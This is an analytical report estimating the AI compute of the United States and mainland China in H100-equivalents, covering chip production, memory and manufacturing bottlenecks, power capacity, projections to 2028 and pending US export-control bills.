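Usage and prices also suggest that China is short of AI chips. CAICT found that daily token use in June 2026 was nearly four times that of December 2025, according to 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026). China's official AI compute grew by only 37% over the same six months. After two years of price cuts, the average price of Chinese model services roughly doubled, from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026. Scarce chips may not explain the whole increase, because the services also became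 about twice as fast, and running a service faster for each user usually reduces the number of users each chip can serve.

A shortage gives owners a reason to use idle chips, so the 2024 utilisation rates are probably too low for late 2026. If the share of hours in use has risen from a third to 60%, the top of the range that the Chinese reports describe as reasonable for public clouds, the same chips do 1.8 times as much work. Of the 2.5 to 2.9 million H100e in mainland China, the number in use at any moment would have risen from about 0.8–1.0 million to 1.5–1.7 million.

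Higher demand can bring only some idle chips back into use. A remote data centre can take on work that tolerates delay, such as processing documents overnight, but a few hundred chips in each of 30 cities can't serve as a training cluster. To build one, owners would have to move the chips or replace them.

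## Comparing China's total with that of the United States

"American compute" can mean the chips that American companies own or the chips inside the United States. Most of these chips fit both descriptions, but American companies also own large data centres abroad, some of which serve Chinese customers. The end of 2025 is the best date for a comparison because Epoch AI's world total and ChinaTalk's count of Chinese chips both run to about that date.

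### The world total

Epoch AI's figures for the world's total AI compute seem to conflict. The total was more than 15 million H100e in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, and about 20 million in April. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, then reported from Epoch AI's July data that more than 60 very large sites together had about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a world total of about 44 million H100e.

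Most of the conflict disappears once each figure has a date. A rough calculation carries the total forward from the end of 2025:

1. The world total tripled in 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, so about 13.3 million of the 20 million H100e were sold that year.
2. Quarterly sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, or 26% a quarter. For the four quarters of 2025 to add up to 13.3 million, the last must have been about 4.5 million.
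3. At the same growth rate, sales in the first three quarters of 2026 were 5.7, 7.2 and 9.0 million.

| End of | World total by this calculation | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 15.5 million H100e | more than 15 million (January 2026) |
| December 2025 | 20 million (starting point) | about 20 million (April 2026) |
| June 2026 | 33 million | |
| July 2026 | 36 million | about 44 million (worked back from Liang) |
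| October 2026 | 46 million | |

The January figure probably left out the last quarter of 2025. The calculation also fits what is known about Google's own chips (TPUs), which made up almost 20% of the world total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI says Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, which would be 22% of that quarter's sales.

The July figure is still too high. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* finds that the total has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but even that rate gives only 40 million. The rate is probably too fast for 2026, because the average includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold, according to Epoch AI. Some of the sites in Liang's group are also still under construction. If the 12 million H100e includes their unfinished capacity, dividing it by a share of deployed compute overstates the world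 total.

### American owners and American sites

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute (14.2 million H100e) at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. That total excludes smaller American owners such as CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. King includes a wider group of American cloud companies and gets about 16 million H100e, or 80% of the world total. King's figure is the better estimate of American-owned compute, though it may be slightly low because universities, government laboratories and other companies also own chips.

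Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them, not the AI developer that uses them. Almost all of the 1.7 million H100e that OpenAI uses are therefore already in the totals for Microsoft, Oracle and other cloud companies. Adding them again would inflate the American total by about a tenth.

Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where AI chips are. This works because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan and have to be exported from there (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). By this method, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself.

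The American share of the world total works out at 68% at the end of 2025. Of the 33 million H100e sold by the end of June 2026, the American share was 72%, or 23.7 million. Subtracting the American share of sales in the first half of 2026, which was 78% of 12.9 million, leaves 13.6 million at the end of 2025. If both American figures are right, American companies had at least 2.4 million H100e in other countries.

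何 also reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the compute. The average chip in China therefore has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere, so comparing chip counts would make the gap look much too small.

### The ratio at the end of 2025

The Chinese figures in the table come from the earlier chip count. The low end of each range uses ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate, and the high end uses Epoch AI's.

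| What the ratio compares | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that each country's companies own, without smuggled chips | 16 million H100e | 1 million | 16 to 1 |
| American-owned chips and all chips in mainland China | 16 million | 1.8 to 2.0 million | 8 or 9 to 1 |
| Chips located in each country | 13.6 million | 1.8 to 2.0 million | about 7 to 1 |
| The same as the second row, with rented chips moved to China's side | 15 million | 2.8 to 3.0 million | about 5 to 1 |

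For most purposes, the most useful estimate is that the United States has 5 to 9 times as much compute as China. The 16 to 1 ratio is accurate for legal ownership, but it leaves out nearly half of the compute in mainland China and all the compute that Chinese companies rent.

Counting a million rented H100e as Chinese rather than American reduces the American total by only 6% but raises the Chinese total by about half. Some of the rented chips belong to Japanese or Singaporean companies and were never in the American total, but this hardly affects the comparison, because the ratio is still 5 or 6 to 1 if all 16 million stay on the American side. The amount that Chinese companies rent matters more. Across ChinaTalk's range of 0.6 to 1.8 million, the ratio falls from about 6 to 1 to about 4 to 1. At King's maximum of 9 million, Chinese organisations would be using more compute than all other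 users of American-owned chips combined, which no other evidence suggests.

The American side is also too large in the last row, because cloud companies rent chips to customers in Germany, India and many other countries. Comparing what American and Chinese organisations use would require subtracting those rentals too, but no one has published an estimate of them.

Measuring compute in H100e at 8 bits probably understates the American advantage for work that can use 4-bit numbers. Suppose half of the American total consists of Blackwell chips, which run twice as fast at 4 bits, while few of the chips in China can do this. The American total would then be 24 million H100e, and its ratio to the compute in mainland China would be 12 or 13 to 1 instead of 8 or 9 to 1.

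### The ratio in late 2026

By the end of October 2026, the world total was about 46 million H100e. If American companies still owned 80% of it, they had about 37 million, 13 to 15 times the 2.5 to 2.9 million in mainland China. If China's total includes rented compute, the ratio falls to 9 or 10 to 1.

These ratios are probably too high. The Chinese total assumes that production and smuggling continued at earlier rates, while the world total assumes rapid growth. Epoch AI's customs-based share of 10% also suggests a larger Chinese total. It would give China 3.3 million of the 33 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of June, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 million from the chip count carried forward to the same date.

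If China still had 10% of the world total in October, it had 4.6 million H100e. The United States would then have 8 times as much compute as mainland China, or about 6 times as much if China's rented compute is included. But 10% is an average since 2022, and Epoch AI found that the share of the world's compute owned by Chinese companies had fallen over time, so China's share of recent sales may well be lower. A reasonable range for the US lead in late 2026 is therefore 8 to 15 times without rented compute and 6 to 10 times with it.

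Recent commentary mostly stays within that range. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives the United States a 9-to-1 advantage. Dan Wang puts it at roughly 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published two weeks later. Different definitions could easily explain the difference between the two figures, so it isn't evidence that the US lead shrank.

The customs figures in 何's article put the American share since 2022 at 72% and China's at 10%, a ratio of about 7 to 1. Just before China's 10%, the article gives an American share of 78%, but that figure covers only the first half of 2026. Comparing it with China's 10% would give a plausible but incorrect ratio of nearly 8 to 1, because the two figures cover different periods.

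### Where the figures of 75% and 15% come from

In the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the United States accounts for about 75% of AI supercomputer performance and China for 15%. These shares are based on the combined 16-bit speeds of 470 systems, found through company announcements, the Top500 list and other public sources up to March 2025. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Many articles nevertheless report the figures as shares of the world's AI compute, although the paper's abstract correctly says that the 75% is the US share "in our dataset".

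These shares cover only a list of known machines, but they are easily presented as if they covered whole countries. A heading in the paper's own summary says the United States "hosts 75% of AI supercomputers". Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* used 482 clusters from a similar Epoch AI dataset and concluded that the United States "alone holds 77.6% of global FP16 throughput", with China at 10.8%. The Ghana Report's *Forget GDP* describes similar figures, 75% and about 10%, as shares of global AI computing power.

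The compilers believe that the distribution is broadly representative, but a small difference in coverage between the two countries would change the ratio a great deal. The ratio of American to Chinese capacity in the dataset is 5 to 1. If the compilers found 15% of American capacity but only 10% of Chinese capacity, the true ratio was 3.3 to 1. If they found 15% of American capacity and 20% of Chinese capacity, it was 6.7 to 1.

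The dataset misses compute in both countries, so the comparison could be wrong in either direction. It includes only systems that had at least 1% of the leading machine's performance when they began operating. By March 2025 that threshold was about 2,000 H100s, and much of China's compute was in smaller clusters. The American total is also missing a lot, because Google says little about where it installs its TPUs.

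The Federal Reserve (2026) used the data more carefully. Its staff treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because the data include only verified systems, and left China out of a chart of planned clusters.

The American figure of 75% was close to the 72% that Epoch AI later found from customs records. The Chinese figure of 15% was less accurate, since the customs method gives about 10%. The old ratio of 5 to 1 happens to match the ratio for the end of 2025 with rented compute included, but the dataset doesn't support that later ratio because it sorted machines by location.

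Lists of known sites now cover much more of the world's AI compute than before. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered an estimated 44% of it, at 86 sites. Such lists can still mislead. According to Liang's headline, China has three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres, or 5%, but the rest of its compute may be in smaller sites or harder to find.

### Why the gap in power is smaller

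By the end of 2026 the United States will have 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and China just over 24, according to Everlyn and colleagues. This ratio of 2.3 to 1 is far below any of those for compute. The rest of Asia has about 15 gigawatts, Europe, the Middle East and Africa together about 14, and Latin America about 2. China therefore has 22% of the world's capacity but no more than about 10% of its AI compute.

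One reason is that these gigawatts include data centres that do other work, such as storing photographs or processing bank payments. At Horinger's rate of 476 H100e per megawatt, all the AI chips in mainland China would need 5 to 6 gigawatts, about a quarter of the country's capacity. The United States had roughly 34 million H100e on its territory in October. If these were all H100s, they would need about 47 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. The real figure is lower because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, but American chips would have to be more than three times as efficient as H100s for AI to need only a quarter of American capacity.

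Many of China's chips also do less computation for the same power. ChinaTalk's counts of the H20, the Ascend 910B and the Ascend 910C add up to about 934,000 H100e. At the power ratings given earlier, these chips would draw about 1,300 megawatts. That is 720 H100e per megawatt, compared with 1,430 for a fleet made up entirely of H100s. So even if China and the United States devoted equal power to AI, China would get much less compute from it.

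The 24 gigawatts includes vacant halls, which account for some of the remaining difference. It excludes the data centres that Chinese companies lease in Malaysia and elsewhere, which count towards the total for the rest of Asia.

The Chinese figure is also uncertain. Everlyn and colleagues based it on a map of more than 1,000 facilities, but they note that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15. If their figure is about right, China has enough buildings and electricity for many more chips than it now has. A power ratio is therefore a better guide to how many chips China could run if it obtained them than to how many it is running now.

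### The ratio as a policy target

Moolenaar proposed the 10% cap in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in December 2025. According to ChinaTalk, the proposal also took memory and network bandwidth into account. Moolenaar wanted to prevent "death by a thousand sub‐threshold chips", in which China builds up a dangerous total from chips that are each weak enough to export.

Nobody knew China's total precisely enough to enforce the cap. Ten per cent of American-owned compute, the level of the cap, was 1.6 million H100e at the end of 2025. The central estimates for mainland China, 1.8 to 2.0 million, were above that, but the uncertainty range of 1.4 to 2.7 million extended below it. An official deciding on a licence for 100,000 chips could not have known whether China was already over the cap.

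The cap would also have risen whenever American companies bought more chips. By October 2026 it would have been about 3.7 million H100e, which would have allowed China roughly another million H200s if rented compute didn't count, but would already have been about reached if it did. The cap would have let China roughly double its compute in ten months, if it could get the chips, simply because American companies had more than doubled theirs.

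ChinaTalk argues that total compute is the wrong thing to cap, using its example of two imaginary countries with equal totals but unequal abilities to train models. The objection is good if the aim is to stop China from training frontier models. It is weaker if the aim is to limit how many copies of a finished model China can run, since weak chips can do much of that work. ChinaTalk accepts that total compute matters for spreading AI through an economy.

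In April 2026 Moolenaar introduced the SCALE Act, which would instead allow exports of chips with up to 110% of the performance of the best chips that China can already make at scale. If the Ascend 910C, at 0.77 H100e, were the best such chip and performance were measured by arithmetic speed, the limit would be about 0.85 H100e. That would exclude the H200, at about one H100e, but allow the H20, at 0.15.

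A test based on memory bandwidth would block the H20, which a test based only on arithmetic would allow. The 910C has a bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second, which gives a limit of about 3.5 terabytes per second, and the H20 has 4. Huawei's Ascend 950DT also has 4 terabytes per second, so the H20 would pass either test once Huawei could make the 950DT at scale.

ChinaTalk prefers this approach because a chip's performance is easier to observe than a country's total. That is true of a published specification, but officials would still have to decide when Chinese production had reached "scale". Production is hard to estimate, and ChinaTalk's own range for 910C output in 2026 is 300,000 to 600,000 chips. A limit on performance also does not restrict quantity. A million chips at 0.85 H100e each would add 850,000 H100e to China's total, nearly as much as all the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's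 count, so Moolenaar's worry about large numbers of weaker chips would remain.

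## Projecting how the ratio will change

In late 2026 the United States had roughly 8 to 15 times as much compute as mainland China. Projecting that ratio requires estimating how much compute each country adds in a year, which is the number of new chips multiplied by the performance of each. Over time the ratio of total compute moves towards the ratio of these annual additions. If China doubled its compute in a year, the ratio would still rise if the United States more than doubled its own.

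### Huawei's and Nvidia's output

The largest chip designers on each side are the best place to start. Epoch AI estimates their output for 2026 as follows.

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| H100e per chip | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
| Total H100e | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 times |

Huawei's output is just under 4% of Nvidia's, and even at the top of Epoch AI's uncertainty range it reaches only 6%.

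These two companies are not the whole of either country's supply. A rough calculation for 2026 extends the comparison:

1. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the AI compute that Chinese designers produce. All of them together therefore made about 1.1 million H100e.
2. Smuggled chips at the 2025 rate add 0.3 to 0.5 million, and licensed H200s at most 0.1 million. China's additions come to 1.5 to 1.7 million.
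3. If world sales kept growing at their earlier quarterly rate, they reached about 33 million H100e in 2026. American companies' usual 80% share would be about 27 million.

The United States therefore added 16 to 18 times as much compute as China. Its total grew from 8 or 9 times China's at the start of the year to about 12 times at the end, when it had 43 million H100e and China had roughly 3.5 million. That Chinese total is higher than the earlier count projected forward to October, because Epoch AI's production estimate is more than double the rate used in that projection. The Chinese total also includes new chips that may not start running until 2027.

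### The memory limit

A finished AI chip is a package that holds one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei has had trouble getting enough HBM, and its 2026 output depends on four different supplies of memory.

| Ascend model | Where the memory comes from | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | A slower type of memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
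| 910C | Foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

China has a stockpile of HBM because the United States announced export controls on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until the end of the month. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), found that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in between. China's total came to about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs at eight stacks each. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

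After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on Chinese memory makers, above all CXMT. In August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, an advanced type of HBM. Two months later, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's chips worked, compared with about 70% at the market leader, SK Hynix of South Korea. If 25% work, CXMT has to process 2.8 times as much silicon as SK Hynix to make the same amount of usable memory. One of Reuters' sources said that CXMT's product performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

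Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 may be too high, because CXMT expected to start limited production by the end of December. Epoch AI's model includes a five-month lag between starting a memory wafer (the silicon disc on which chips are printed) and finishing an AI chip. Unless CXMT and its smaller rival XMC were already making enough of an older type of HBM, many of those chips will arrive in 2027. Without any of them, Huawei's 2026 output would be 14% lower.

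Huawei has partly avoided the shortage by designing the 950PR to use slower memory. The chip has half the memory bandwidth of a 910C. Bandwidth matters less for reading a user's prompt than for writing the answer, so Huawei sells the chip for reading prompts. This keeps chip numbers up, but half of Huawei's 2026 output is poorly suited to much of inference.

Prices also point to a shortage. Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised their prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs rose. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that Cambricon's sales fell short of expectations as its chip supply tightened. The shortage should ease, since the headline of *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, from Tom's Hardware, suggests mass production in 2027. Epoch AI's model projects that CXMT will start 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000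 a month at the end of 2028.

### The limit on chip performance

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet light and print very fine patterns in one pass. Export controls keep these machines out of China, so SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses an older kind and prints the finest layers in several passes. The extra passes take longer, cost more and create more chances for defects on each wafer.

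Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than a "5 nm" process before the end of the decade. Such names label generations of process and no longer measure anything on the chip. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors, the switches that make up a circuit, into a square millimetre. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fits 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

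Huawei can make up for low density by using larger dies, but larger dies are more likely to contain defects. The share of dies that work is roughly *e*^(−*AD*), where *A* is the die's area and *D* is the number of defects per square millimetre. Epoch AI assumes for illustration that 70% of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, which implies 0.0026 defects per square millimetre.

| Die | Area | Share that works |
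|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone chip | 137 mm² | 70% |
| Each of the two dies in an Ascend 950 | about 400 mm² | 35% |
| Each of the two dies in an Ascend 910C | about 665 mm² | 18% |
| Roughly the largest die that can be printed | 800 mm² | 12% |

Huawei's newer chip, the 950, is slower than its older 910C, probably because of a change in how the dies are made. TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei, in breach of US export controls, and many went into 910Cs. For the 950, Huawei relies mainly on SMIC and uses smaller dies, which roughly doubles the share of dies that work but cuts the chip's arithmetic speed by a third.

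Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two chip generations, the 960 and the 970. SMIC's next process adds only about 20% to transistor density, so most of the fourfold gain must come from putting more silicon in each package, and larger packages are harder to assemble without faults. Nvidia is enlarging its packages too. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip in 2027 to do 17.5 times as much 4-bit arithmetic as Huawei's best, up from about 7 times now.

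Huawei has brought part of this plan forward and now intends to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). That puts the training version three quarters ahead of schedule, but Huawei also admitted that supply can't keep up with demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). The better design will help less if Huawei has too little memory to build it in quantity.

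In the longer term, Huawei is relying on stacking layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips and does not plan a stacked AI chip until 2030. Stacking is much harder with large dies because both dies in a stack have to work, and larger dies are more likely to have defects. At the defect rate above, about half of two-layer stacks of phone chips would be good, but only about 1% of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies would be. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic in 2028, using a process far denser than SMIC's.

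### Epoch AI's scenarios to 2030

| Year and memory supply | Huawei's output in H100e | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 880,000 | just under 4% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | just under 1 million | about 1% |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM | 11 million | about 11% |
| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's output in 2028 |

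In the smuggling scenario, Huawei would have to obtain more than $40 billion worth of memory in a year, nearly nine times the value of all the chips that Megaspeed imported. Epoch AI calls this implausible and includes it to show that even smuggling on that scale would not close the gap. The 2030 scenario assumes that China makes 18 times as much HBM as at the end of 2026. Nvidia will almost certainly be producing more in 2030 than in 2028, so the percentage in the last row makes Huawei look closer to Nvidia than it would be.

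The main obstacle also changes in these scenarios. If only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM are counted, Nvidia has nearly 200 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026, because it has 73 times as much usable memory and gets 2.7 times as much arithmetic from each gigabyte. By 2028 the gap narrows to about 100-fold, as Nvidia's advantage in memory falls to 11-fold but its advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte rises to 9-fold. Adding memory therefore narrows the gap less each year unless Huawei's chips also improve.

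Huawei compares better with Nvidia when output is measured in memory bandwidth, which often limits inference. On that measure, Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM would reach 3.2% of Nvidia's output in 2028, three times their share when output is measured in arithmetic.

### Reasons to expect more from China

Patel and colleagues think China can already make far more logic dies than it can use. They estimate SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call these figures conservative. Huawei is also building its own factories.

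A rough calculation supports them. A standard wafer holds about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. If 35% work, that gives about 50 good dies, enough for 25 Ascend 950s. At that rate, 1.5 million chips a year would take 5,000 wafers a month, only 8% of SMIC's capacity for 2026. Patel and colleagues estimated that, with enough HBM, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. That would be about 3.9 million H100e, or 17% of Nvidia's output instead of 4%.

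The strongest reason to think that Epoch AI's forecast for 2028 could be too low is that the logic dies will be ready if CXMT solves its production problems early. But spare capacity would not last if output rose tenfold. The smuggling scenario needs about 11 million chips. If each used twice as much silicon as an Ascend 950, SMIC would have to devote 73,000 wafers a month to them, nearly all it is expected to have in 2027.

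Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, Alibaba and Baidu, add less to the forecast than might be expected from their number, because they need the same memory as Huawei and so grow partly at its expense. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as these designers expand.

In June 2026 Beijing was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centres, according to Bloomberg, as cited in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026). State telecoms companies would run most of the sites and link them into one system by 2028. Chinese suppliers would have to provide at least 80% of the core technology, including the chips.

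If half the money went on chips at $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT, it would buy about 1.5 million a year, which is everything Huawei makes now. The plan guarantees Huawei a market and gives its suppliers a reason to invest, but the money can't buy more chips than manufacturers are able to produce. The 80% rule could even reduce the compute China gets for its money, because at Epoch AI's prices an Nvidia B300 does 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as a 950DT.

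### Can cheap electricity make up for weak chips?

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Tian and Wen, 2026). China plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, more than the European Union's total capacity. Jensen Huang's argument that China can compensate for weaker chips by using more of them depends on this abundant electricity.

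Suppose China wanted to match the 43 million H100e that American companies owned at the end of 2026, using only Huawei chips:

1. Huawei's Horinger site gets about 476 H100e from each megawatt. At that rate, 43 million H100e would need 90 gigawatts.
2. Running all year, they would use 0.79 trillion kilowatt-hours. That is 7.5% of what China generated in 2025. It would be 18% of American generation.
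3. At its 2026 rate of 880,000 H100e a year, Huawei would need 49 years to make the chips.

Huang is therefore right that China could power them. The difficulty is making them, and more power stations don't help with that.

Cheap electricity doesn't save much money either. At Horinger's rate, one H100e uses about 18,400 kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost $920 at an assumed price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Buying the same amount of compute in 910Cs costs about $25,600, so five years of free electricity would save less than a fifth of the price of the chips.

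Even China's power supply would fall short if China tried to match Nvidia's future output. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100e in 2028. At Horinger's power use per H100e, that single year's output would need 210 gigawatts. China plans to add an average of 300 gigawatts of capacity a year, two-thirds of it renewable, but wind and solar plants often run well below full output. If renewables average a fifth of their capacity and other plants half, the new plants would supply about 90 gigawatts. Future Ascends should be more efficient than those at Horinger, but they would have to be more than twice as efficient even if AI took all the new electricity.

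China's advantage in power matters more if the United States runs short. Tian and Wen cite International Energy Agency figures showing that transmission lines in advanced economies can take four to eight years to build and that waiting times for important grid equipment have doubled in three years. OpenAI warns of an "electron gap" with China, although it also wants faster permission to build. DIGITIMES's *In US-China AI data center race* (2026) forecasts in its headline that the United States will have 118 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, about double the present capacity, and predicts that a substantial American lead will last until then. If that forecast is right, the lack of power will slow American growth but not stop it.

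### How earlier forecasts have done

Two forecasts for 2026 can now be compared with Epoch AI's estimates. McGuire made one in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, and Patel and colleagues made the other three months earlier.

| Forecast for 2026 | Predicted | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, Huawei's chips, middle case | 1 million | 1.5 million |
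| McGuire, Huawei's chips, high case | 2 million | 1.5 million |
| McGuire, Nvidia's chips | 6.75 million | 5.9 million |
| McGuire, Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's | under 3% (middle) or 4–5% (high) | just under 4% |
| Patel and colleagues, Huawei's chips without smuggled memory | 250,000 to 300,000 | about 1.4 million |

McGuire's main conclusion, that Huawei would produce only a few per cent of Nvidia's compute, has held up well, but the middle case underestimated Huawei's production in both years. For 2025, the middle case was 400,000 chips and the high case was 800,000, which McGuire described as double the highest public estimates. However, Patel and colleagues had already published a figure of 805,000, and Epoch AI now estimates 800,000.

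Patel and colleagues correctly predicted that memory would be the bottleneck but overestimated how much it would limit production. They expected the foreign stockpile to be gone by the end of 2025 and thought slower memory unsuitable for leading models. Huawei still had foreign HBM for hundreds of thousands of chips and built 750,000 more with the slower kind. Their figure for chips with Chinese HBM is close to Epoch AI's 240,000, but the two estimates are not fully independent because Epoch AI took its figures for CXMT's wafers from SemiAnalysis.

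Epoch AI's numbers are estimates, although the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei also expected to ship 1.5 million chips. Both forecasts underestimated how well Huawei could work around a shortage, so a projection should include a case in which Chinese output is double the central estimate.

### The ratio at the end of 2028

The figures above are enough for a rough projection of the ratio of American-owned compute to compute in mainland China. The projection starts at the end of 2026, with 43 million H100e American-owned and 3.5 million in mainland China.

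1. Nvidia's output grows from 23 million H100e in 2026 to 100 million in 2028. Steady growth would make it 48 million in 2027. If American companies take 80%, they add about 120 million in two years. This leaves out Google's and Amazon's own chips, so it is probably too low.
2. Huawei makes about 1% as much as Nvidia with Chinese HBM, or 1.5 million over the two years. Other Chinese designers make 0.7 million with their share of the same memory.
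3. Chips with slower memory add 0.8 million if their production stays at its 2026 level.
4. Smuggled chips add another 0.8 million if smuggling continues at about 0.4 million a year.

China would then have 7.3 million H100e and American companies 163 million, a ratio of 22 to 1. Each of the other rows in the table changes one assumption.

| Case | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
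| End of 2026 | 3.5 million | 43 million | 12 to 1 |
| End of 2028, central case | 7.3 million | 163 million | 22 to 1 |
| Chinese factories make twice as much | 10.3 million | 163 million | 16 to 1 |
| The United States can power only half of its new chips | 7.3 million | 103 million | 14 to 1 |
| China buys 7.5 million H200s | 14.8 million | 163 million | 11 to 1 |
| Huawei gets ten times as much smuggled HBM in 2028 | 17.3 million | 163 million | 9 to 1 |

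In the central case, China's compute doubles in two years, and the American lead nearly doubles too. Only large American chip sales to China or memory smuggling on an implausible scale would narrow the gap.

The case in which America runs short of power is more realistic than it may seem. If American data-centre capacity grows steadily towards 118 gigawatts, about 31 gigawatts will be added in 2027 and 2028. To run 120 million H100e on that, American companies would need chips that do more than five times as much computation per megawatt as H100s. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell, which would be enough if it held for all workloads. But manufacturers usually choose favourable tests, and some of the new capacity will not be for AI.

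The H200 sales case assumes that China buys 3 million chips in 2027 and 4.5 million in 2028. These figures come from McGuire's scenario for 2026 and 2027, shifted a year later because very few H200s reached China in 2026. If both governments reversed course and allowed sales on that scale, the imported chips would add more compute by 2028 than the chips made in all of China's own factories.

### Bills before Congress

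Congress may soon ban sales of chips better than the H200. On 8 December 2026 the House and Senate released drafts of the annual defence bill containing the same text from three export-control bills (Stan, 2026, *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*). As of 9 December neither chamber had voted. The Business Times expected the measures to pass within days (*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). Congress dropped a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the previous year's bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support.

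| Bill | What it would do | Likely effect on the projection |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Make the Commerce Department refuse licences for Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | Prevents a large rise in legal sales |
| Chip Security Act | Give the department a year to require proof, such as audits or location checks, that exported chips have not been smuggled | Could reduce smuggling from about 2028 |
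| MATCH Act | Give allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking tools, after which the US would apply its own rules to their companies | Could slow SMIC and CXMT |

The AI Overwatch Act would change little at first, because Nvidia already can't sell Blackwells to China. The act also appears to leave case-by-case licensing of H200s in place (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The case with 7.5 million H200s would therefore remain legally possible. The defence bill would also require a licence rule for remote access to AI chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The department already introduced such a rule in November, but a later administration could not by itself repeal a requirement set in law.

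The MATCH Act could matter most in the long run because it would affect how many chips China can make. It would require licences for servicing machines in Chinese factories, so it could reduce the output of equipment that SMIC and CXMT already own. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill had been softened but would still stop exports of several critical tools. The bill exempts foreign-owned factories in China and would expire after five years.

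Its 150-day deadline could also give Chinese companies enough time to stockpile chipmaking tools. Patel and colleagues describe how they have rushed to buy years' worth of equipment whenever Japan and the Netherlands were slower than Washington to impose controls. The HBM stockpile, most of which arrived in the weeks before a deadline, has supported Huawei's production for two years.

The Dutch government opposes the bill on behalf of ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, which warns that it could provoke Chinese retaliation. Beijing had already denounced the three measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Retaliation could also slow the growth of US compute, because the United States imports many of its grid transformers, some of them from China, and without them new data centres would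 wait longer for electricity.

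## Testing whether the total is enough for one frontier training run

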